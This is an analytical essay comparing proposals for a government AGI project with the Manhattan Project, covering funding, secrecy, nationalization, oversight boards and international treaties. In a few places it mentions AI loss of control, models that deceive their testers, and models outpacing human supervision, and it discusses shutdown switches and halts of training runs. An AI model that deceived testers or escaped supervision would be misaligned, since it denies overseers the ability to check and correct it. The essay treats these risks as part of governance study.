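Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, describes how much the Genesis Mission depends on partners. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion, including computing power and access to their models, and about 70 organizations have joined a consortium. The Energy Department has no leading AI model of its own to contribute, so in this respect it needs the companies more than Groves did.

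The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget year, and both chambers of Congress refused. In November 2026 a Senate committee recommended at most about $468 million for work related to the Genesis Mission. The hidden appropriation for the bomb in 1944 was worth roughly $15 billion in today's money, more than thirty times the committee's figure.

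The final figure was still undecided in early December, and the program was running at the previous year's level under a stopgap law due to expire at midnight on December 11. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official in charge, told Wilkinson that he had no bigger priority than Congress and that the program could not succeed on the scale he wanted "without Congress making it their own". Zhang notes that Gil has also had to deny reports that his office was diverting other research money to the program.

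The Genesis Mission borrows the Manhattan Project's urgency, at least in its rhetoric, and its use of public money, though on a modest scale. A president started it without a congressional vote, but Congress knows what it is funding and has cut the budget.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates policy, in a social media post on October 4, 2026. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'*, writes that its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, and to keep the United States ahead. The name doesn't imply that the Force is racing to build superintelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for all AI and had ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

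Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). The vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury are also members.

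The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from the first official meeting on October 15, when the members adopted a charter. The report would then be due around February 12, 2027.

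At that meeting they asked the president's science advisers for a separate study of cybersecurity, biological dangers and control over AI models. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account. One of the Force's aims is to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). But its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or a failure to take responsibility. Michael is building a system for companies to alert the government to hacks and other problems.

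It is unclear what the Force could do to a company that ignored the warning. Its work builds on an accord that six companies signed in September, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee repairs. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding", which suggests it isn't legally binding. Some of the Force's leaders have powers through their regular jobs. Ferguson's agency, for example, can sue companies that deceive the public, which might include one that advertised its audits and then skipped them. Whether the Force will ask Congress for powers of its own may not be known until it reports.

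At least one government AI office now tells the public less about its work. The Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office on Trump's orders and redesigned its website. On November 24, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the office to tell the public more, as it used to. This is far from wartime secrecy, since the office's existence is public. The Pentagon also appears to be mainly a customer for AI. In June, Trump directed national security agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source systems, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

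### Calls to nationalize the AI companies

In 2026 a different group started calling for the government to own AI. Most of them are on the left, and they worry more about a few executives holding too much power than about China.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June that the public take half the stock of the major AI companies and hold it in a national fund. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier quote the senator's complaint that a few billionaires are deciding humanity's future with "virtually no democratic input". They agree with his goals but would prefer that federal or state governments build and run their own AI models. The Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026) calls this an "AI Public Option".

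By August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) had gone further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, arguing that both companies began with promises to serve humanity and then gave in to the market. The socialist magazine Jacobin also goes further than the senator in *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026).

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) says the government should seize the companies without compensation. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and treats its ownership as a question of whether the people are sovereign. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders first. The Commission's proposal, which aims to help the companies win a race, relies on the same law for its DX rating.

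It would probably not extend that far. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

Public ownership has some support outside the left. Trump said in June that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, musing that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". It also reports that the head of the defense contractor Palantir expects nationalization if technology companies take people's office jobs and also refuse to help the military. Free-market groups oppose all of this, including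 the R Street Institute, which published *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*.

Left-wing supporters of nationalization borrow little from the Manhattan Project except government control. The wartime government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, although companies ran them. Groves used that control to finish a weapon quickly and secretly, whereas Senator Sanders wants voters to have more say and a share of the profits.

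### Secret or public, national or shared

The table places the proposals on two scales, one from secret to public and the other from controlled by one country to shared by several. A project can also be both public and secret, since people may know it exists without knowing what its scientists have found.

| Proposal or program | What it borrows | Secret or public | National or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
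| Manhattan Project, for comparison | – | Secret, including its existence | National, with British and Canadian help |
| Aschenbrenner's "Project" | All five features | Secret research | American-led, with allies |
| The Commission's program | Urgency, public money, getting there first | Proposed openly, with secrecy undecided | National |
| Harris and Harris | All five features, with ownership undecided | Secret research, with oversight | National |
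| Classified AI research | Secrecy | Secret findings under a public law | National |
| Genesis Mission | Urgency, some public money | Mostly public | National |
| Super Intelligence Force | Central coordination, staying ahead | Known to the public, with unclear powers | National |
| Nationalization | Government control | Public | National |

None of these proposals requires hiding a program's existence from Congress, so the strongest complaint about the 1944 appropriation, that most members didn't know there was anything to ask about, doesn't apply to any of them as written. In practice, it is most likely to apply to Aschenbrenner's Project and the Harrises' plan, because outsiders would find it hard to judge research they couldn't see. A critic of Senator Sanders's plan can object to its cost or to political control of companies, but not to secrecy. Classification raises a free speech problem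 that the Genesis Mission doesn't.

The proposals differ much less in the national column. Only Aschenbrenner would give other governments a formal role, starting with allies. The Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed in 1946 would have been the opposite of the Manhattan Project in this respect, as would an AGI project run jointly by rival states.

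## What does the precedent show about a secret or unilateral AGI project?

The Manhattan Project is evidence of how a secret program goes wrong. Many of its failures had little to do with nuclear technology and came from secrecy and haste, which an AGI project could easily repeat. But it is a single case from a world war eighty years ago, so it can't prove that a secret AGI project would be illegitimate.

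### How far does the comparison hold?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to Hatz, critics of the comparison object that software is harder to see and count than uranium, companies do most AI development, and AI changes faster than governments can respond. She still finds the comparison useful, partly as a warning about nuclear policies that would fail for AI because AI is different. But she included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so most of the writers had already decided the comparison was worth making.

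Rebecca Gibbons is more critical. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she argues that analysts have neglected three parts of the analogy: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She sees a real likeness in control, because a president can order a nuclear attack alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. The harm from a model would come later, through people who misused it. That delay matters for legitimacy because a company can take weeks to consult other people before releasing a model, while a president facing incoming missiles has minutes to decide.

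Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 list of differences is the most useful one for judging legitimacy. Some of them make a secret AGI project harder to justify than the Manhattan Project was. Roosevelt was fighting a declared war, and there was a real chance that Hitler would get the bomb first. A president who started a secret AGI project today would face a rivalry with China, which is dangerous but leaves time to consult Congress.

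Other countries may also have more to lose from an AGI project than they did from the Manhattan Project. A country gains little from extra nuclear weapons once it can survive a first strike and retaliate, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops adding to a country's power. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb about four years after Hiroshima, but countries shut out of an AGI project might never catch up, which gives them a stronger claim to a say in it.

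AI is also harder to make safe. Hans Bethe could show by calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, which strengthens the case for letting outsiders check the work.

Some of the differences favor a government that wants such a project. The United States would have had no bomb in 1945 if Roosevelt had refused to pay for the factories, but companies will go on trying to build AGI even if a president refuses to. The alternative to a government project may be a private one run by unelected executives. AGI would also be useful for nearly everything, while Los Alamos was designing a weapon to destroy cities. Elizabeth Anscombe's objection that no vote can authorize murder would apply to some uses of AGI, but not to building it. But AGI's broad usefulness also gives more people a reason to expect a say, since it could take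 their jobs even if no army ever used it.

Checking on a rival is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. Instruments in other countries can detect a bomb test, but a data center training a dangerous model looks from outside much like one serving customers. A government that can't tell whether its rival has stopped has a better excuse to continue.

Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the outcome, because one large shock could have changed it. We can't conclude from the Baruch Plan's failure that international control always fails, or from the bomb project's success that secrecy works. They recommend studying how people made decisions along the way.

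### The case against a secret AGI project

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a secret AGI project would leave a few dozen people to judge risks to everyone. Outside researchers could not check whether its models were safe, and the few people controlling them could gain enormous power.

The Manhattan Project supports the first part of this argument, as the neglected British report on fast neutrons and Groves's bad forecast of the Soviet bomb both show. Belfield (2024) adds Cold War examples in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Secrecy contributed to American panics about a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and to Soviet fears of falling behind on biological weapons, all of which encouraged arms races.

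Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, are more concerned with public trust. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue that people adopt only technology they trust, and that secret, military and centralized development is the surest way to make them suspicious. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public support because people associated it with the bomb and feared radiation. They also think a Manhattan Project for AGI would encourage a race to build power plants and data centers, and that China might win it.

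They would rather copy the Apollo program, which was public and run by civilians. Apollo took about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project, roughly 0.4 percent a year, which would be about $100 billion a year today.

Their argument is mainly about whether a secret project would work well for the United States. A government might keep the public's trust by hiding a project successfully, but that would not make the project legitimate. Openness does not prevent a race either, since Apollo was public and still part of one. But Apollo does show that the United States can run an expensive race with a rival in public and win, while the Soviet Union kept its own moon program secret and lost. The comparison is weakest on theft, because nobody could have copied the Apollo program and reached the moon right away.

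### The case for secrecy

The best reason to keep an AGI project secret is to prevent theft. Soviet spies had the design of the plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviets still needed factories and ore. Someone who copied a model's weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing weights.

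RAND ranks security on five levels. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The highest levels would mean investigating researchers' finances and friendships, taking away their phones at the door and having them work in windowless rooms. Belfield doubts that companies would do this unless the government required it of their competitors too, because it would drive away staff and slow research.

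Secrecy could also keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risks of four possible paths for AI. They rate an American national project low for misuse, but high for loss of control over AI, for war and for a lasting bad outcome such as a global dictatorship. They rate the present system, with light regulation of companies, high for misuse and loss of control and medium for the other two. These ratings are judgments, but the lower misuse rating for a national project deserves some weight because Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor a worldwide halt.

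The third reason is that disclosure could set off a race. Stalin ordered his crash program only after Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, and an announcement that an American project was close to AGI might have a similar effect on China. But a government might not be able to hide the project. Soviet scientists noticed when American physicists stopped publishing, and today a rival could notice a huge new data center and the power lines leading to it. If China discovered a project that the United States had denied, it would have good reason to assume the worst about American intentions.

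These arguments justify hiding the weights, the most important methods and the security arrangements. They are much weaker reasons for hiding that the project exists, who runs it, what would make them stop, and most of what they learn about its dangers. Some findings would have to stay secret, such as a way to get a model to help make a biological weapon. But a rival gains little from learning that a model deceived its testers, and citizens who bear the risk have a strong claim to know.

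A company can keep AGI secret too by using its strongest models internally and never releasing them. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that this would not make the models safe, because someone could steal the weights, employees could misuse the models, or the models could speed up AI research until people could no longer supervise it.

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe listed AI's openness as one way it differs from the atomic bomb. That difference is smaller if the most capable models never leave the company. Withholding a dangerous model may be the responsible choice, and it should not count against a company's legitimacy. But the company would still be deciding for people who couldn't vote its executives out, so someone with public authority should know what the model can do.

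### Could better rules repair the failures of 1945?

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts and proposed seven safety features for a US government AGI project. She assumes that the government has already taken over AGI development, and takes no position on whether it should. Her proposals are a good test of how much rules could improve on those Stimson and Groves worked under.

In 1944 officials told seven leaders of Congress about the bomb and asked them to head off questions. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to pass a law creating a board to oversee the AGI project, so members would at least have to debate that law. Congress would also hear from an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency. The secretary of defense already has to send Congress the Pentagon inspector general's findings twice a year and publish them within 60 days, leaving out what would endanger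 national security. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general who understands AI, like the one Congress created to oversee spending in Afghanistan.

Two reports a year would be too slow if the models were changing every few weeks. A committee with a right to current information, like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, would do better, though that committee used what it knew to push for the hydrogen bomb. Congress may also have less leverage than it had in 1944, when the War Department went to its leaders because it needed money. An AGI project that ran largely on companies' money might never have to ask Congress for any, so legislators would need the power to stop particular steps as well as the right to hear about them.

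The scientists at the Met Lab had no reliable way to reach the president, and nobody had to answer Szilard's petition. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that an AGI project copy a procedure of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which lets an employee who disagrees with a decision take it to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AGI project, dissenters could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue their case, and they could appeal.

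For emergencies, she suggests a system like CRITIC, which intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Dissenters would need legal protection too. American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Such a danger would be hard to prove if the disaster has never happened and experts disagree about it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She reports that nobody has tested whether existing whistleblower law covers internal dissent channels.

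This would help an engineer who thought a model was unsafe, but it might not have helped Szilard. He feared what would happen if the bomb worked as designed, and he wanted Truman to offer Japan detailed terms before using it. A technical panel could have ruled that his objection was outside its remit. To fix what went wrong in 1945, the channel would have to accept objections to the purpose of the work and pass them to someone entitled to decide that purpose. It would also have to reach people who knew enough to object, which most workers at Oak Ridge did not.

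Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts the Interim Committee, which could only advise, with her proposed board, whose decisions would bind the project. Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five expert members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have to approve each larger training run and each important new use of a model inside the project. Before work continued, the technical teams would have to show with evidence that it was safe, and more than a simple majority of the board would have to agree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. She doubts that anyone can yet produce such evidence for very advanced AI, and concludes that the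 project would probably have to pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts to be full members of the board, and notes that the four physicists on the Scientific Panel were not members of the Interim Committee. But three of the committee's full members, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, were scientists or engineers who had spent the war organizing research for the government, so the committee had enough expertise but too little independence. An AGI board could easily have the same problem, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. She suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR, but mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR to evaluate their models.

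Hastings-Woodhouse would also limit the board as far as possible to technical safety and leave strategic decisions to others, to keep it from becoming too powerful. A board like hers could have checked the calculation about igniting the atmosphere and might have held up the Trinity test until the Army had moved people who lived downwind. It would have had no say over bombing Hiroshima, the decision that was hardest to defend in 1945, because the bomb worked as its designers intended. Somebody else would have to authorize the use of AGI against another country, and Congress is the obvious candidate because it has the power to declare war.

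The Manhattan Project also never required anyone to ask whether it should continue. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, so that a saboteur could not delay the work for long. The president could also order a halt.

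Such a rule works for sudden dangers, but the Manhattan Project's original justification weakened over months, as officials learned that Germany had no bomb. A law that ended the AGI project's authority every year unless Congress renewed it would handle a gradual change like this better. Congress would need to see the intelligence on foreign rivals before voting, since in 1944 the people who knew about Germany wanted to continue.

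### Could a leading state make a better offer than Baruch's?

None of these rules would give foreigners a say. Baruch's 1946 offer would eventually have given them one, but he asked the Soviet Union to open itself to surveyors while the United States went on making bombs. Hatz cites a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that draws the lesson that rivals will not think an AI plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. Four recent plans would share AGI or hold it back, and each would require the United States to give up something different.

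The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a coalition to develop AGI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban the largest training runs elsewhere on their territory. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win most votes alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

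The plan backs American promises with physical and technical safeguards. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree to major decisions. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares but could not vote. If they bought all 23 percent and the treaty counted only the remaining shares, the American portion would be 52 out of 77, or just over two-thirds. Without the founders' requirement, the United States could then make major decisions alone too.

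China could join, but not as a founder. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train the most advanced models would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill admits that the arrangement is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it as perhaps the only feasible one. He also tells American readers that it "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI". Chinese officials can also read that sentence, which describes almost exactly what Boudreaux warns against.

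Belfield proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and the leading companies, modeled on the program that built the F-35 fighter. He considers it more legitimate than a private or purely national project because several democratic governments would be accountable for it, but less secure than a national project and the least feasible of the three. The United States would probably make the final decisions after consulting its allies, who could withdraw if they objected.

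Belfield contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where he says allies had no part in decisions. That is wrong about Britain, which had a veto over the use of the bomb and formally consented to bombing Japan. Belfield's allies would have more information than Churchill's voters did and could threaten to withhold chips or money, but they would have less formal power than Churchill had.

Belfield would keep rivals outside the project but reassure them with edited results of safety tests, notice of large training runs and eventually inspections. A surprise attack would also be harder to arrange if several governments had to know about it. The offers to rivals are sensible, but agreements with them come last of his five stages, after the project has absorbed most other advanced AI work. By then China would be negotiating with a project that was already far ahead, much as the Soviet Union did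 in 1946.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes keeping AGI in private companies and letting people all over the world buy shares in them. Even China could own a stake, perhaps up to 20 percent of a company. The American government would still regulate the companies, but it would promise not to nationalize them, impose special taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. He thinks this could start at once because it relies on existing property law.

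Bostrom points out that a project owned by the United States would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He cites the fact that Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project as a reason to doubt that even Americans would control it. He compares an American project with worldwide stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership and 0.96 for an American project in which every citizen had an equal stake.

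This is a fair point about who would profit, but it is weaker on consent. A poor farmer in India would face the same danger from AGI as a rich investor in New York but would have no vote unless a government or charity bought shares on the farmer's behalf. Bostrom's example includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, so foreigners could own much of a company and control very little of it. He also concedes that shares would not be enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects now.

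The fourth plan would stop the race to superintelligence rather than share its benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, which might take decades. Both countries would sit on a council where each could veto any decision.

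The treaty would ban new AI training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, somewhat less than some well-known models of 2025 needed, and require approval for those above 10^22. Governments would track down existing AI chips and move any group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. They would also restrict research into better training methods and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers.

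Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead and some of the benefits of better AI, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would hand governments powers they could abuse. They also acknowledge that neither government was ready to sign. They want countries to stop early because preventing the training of a dangerous model is easier than controlling everyone who might run one. Models have improved a good deal since they wrote, so a treaty signed now might need some of the more intrusive controls they hoped to avoid.

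| Plan | When it would begin | How others could check | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch, for comparison | After the US had used two bombs | International inspection and control of dangerous plants | Its bombs, once controls were working |
| Forethought | Before AGI, if members agree | Shared off switches and divided weights | Sole control over major decisions |
| Belfield | With a pilot project, leaving rivals until last | Shared test results, perhaps inspections | Some secrecy and some of the benefits |
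| Bostrom | At once | Mainly shareholders' rights, with no new check on rivals | The option to nationalize, and some profits and votes |
| Scher and colleagues | Before anyone trains a dangerous system | Chip tracking, inspections and interviews | Its lead and its pursuit of superintelligence |

All four could improve on Baruch's timing, since a government could propose any of them before anyone had used AGI against another country. In 1944, Niels Bohr wanted talks before the atomic bomb was used. Bostrom's plan is the quickest to start because it needs no treaty, but it does the least to slow a race.

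Checking compliance may be easier in one respect than it was in 1946, because the supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each nuclear-related good under export controls, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants thought uranium was a similar bottleneck, but prospectors later found more of it.

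An agreement that relies on tracking chips could fail in a similar way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that takes 1,000 chips today would take about four in five years, and inspectors could not find every set of four chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, although ideas are much harder to count than chips.

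Of these plans, the treaty requires the largest sacrifice from the United States and is the only one that gives China equal power from the start, so it best answers the complaint that Baruch wanted to preserve an American monopoly. Other countries would have far less say, because the two governments would hold vetoes over a worldwide ban and could use sanctions or stronger measures against countries that refused to join. MacAskill's coalition would give more governments a vote, but China would have to choose between accepting American leadership and losing access to trade.

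A leading state could make a better offer than Baruch's before choosing one of these plans. It could propose a short pause in its largest training runs during talks, provided that China paused too and each side could check that the other had. Henry Stimson proposed a similar plan in September 1945 but never explained how to check compliance. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. By that estimate, a three-month pause would use up about half of the US lead even if China cheated from the first day.

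Verifying an AI treaty would take preparation, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the United States start developing ways to do it now, at one of the national laboratories. She would keep this work outside the secret part of an AGI project, so that foreign scientists could help and other governments would have a reason to trust the results. China might still refuse a treaty, as Stalin probably would have refused any offer in 1946. The United States would find out by asking, and could restart its training runs the next day if China refused.
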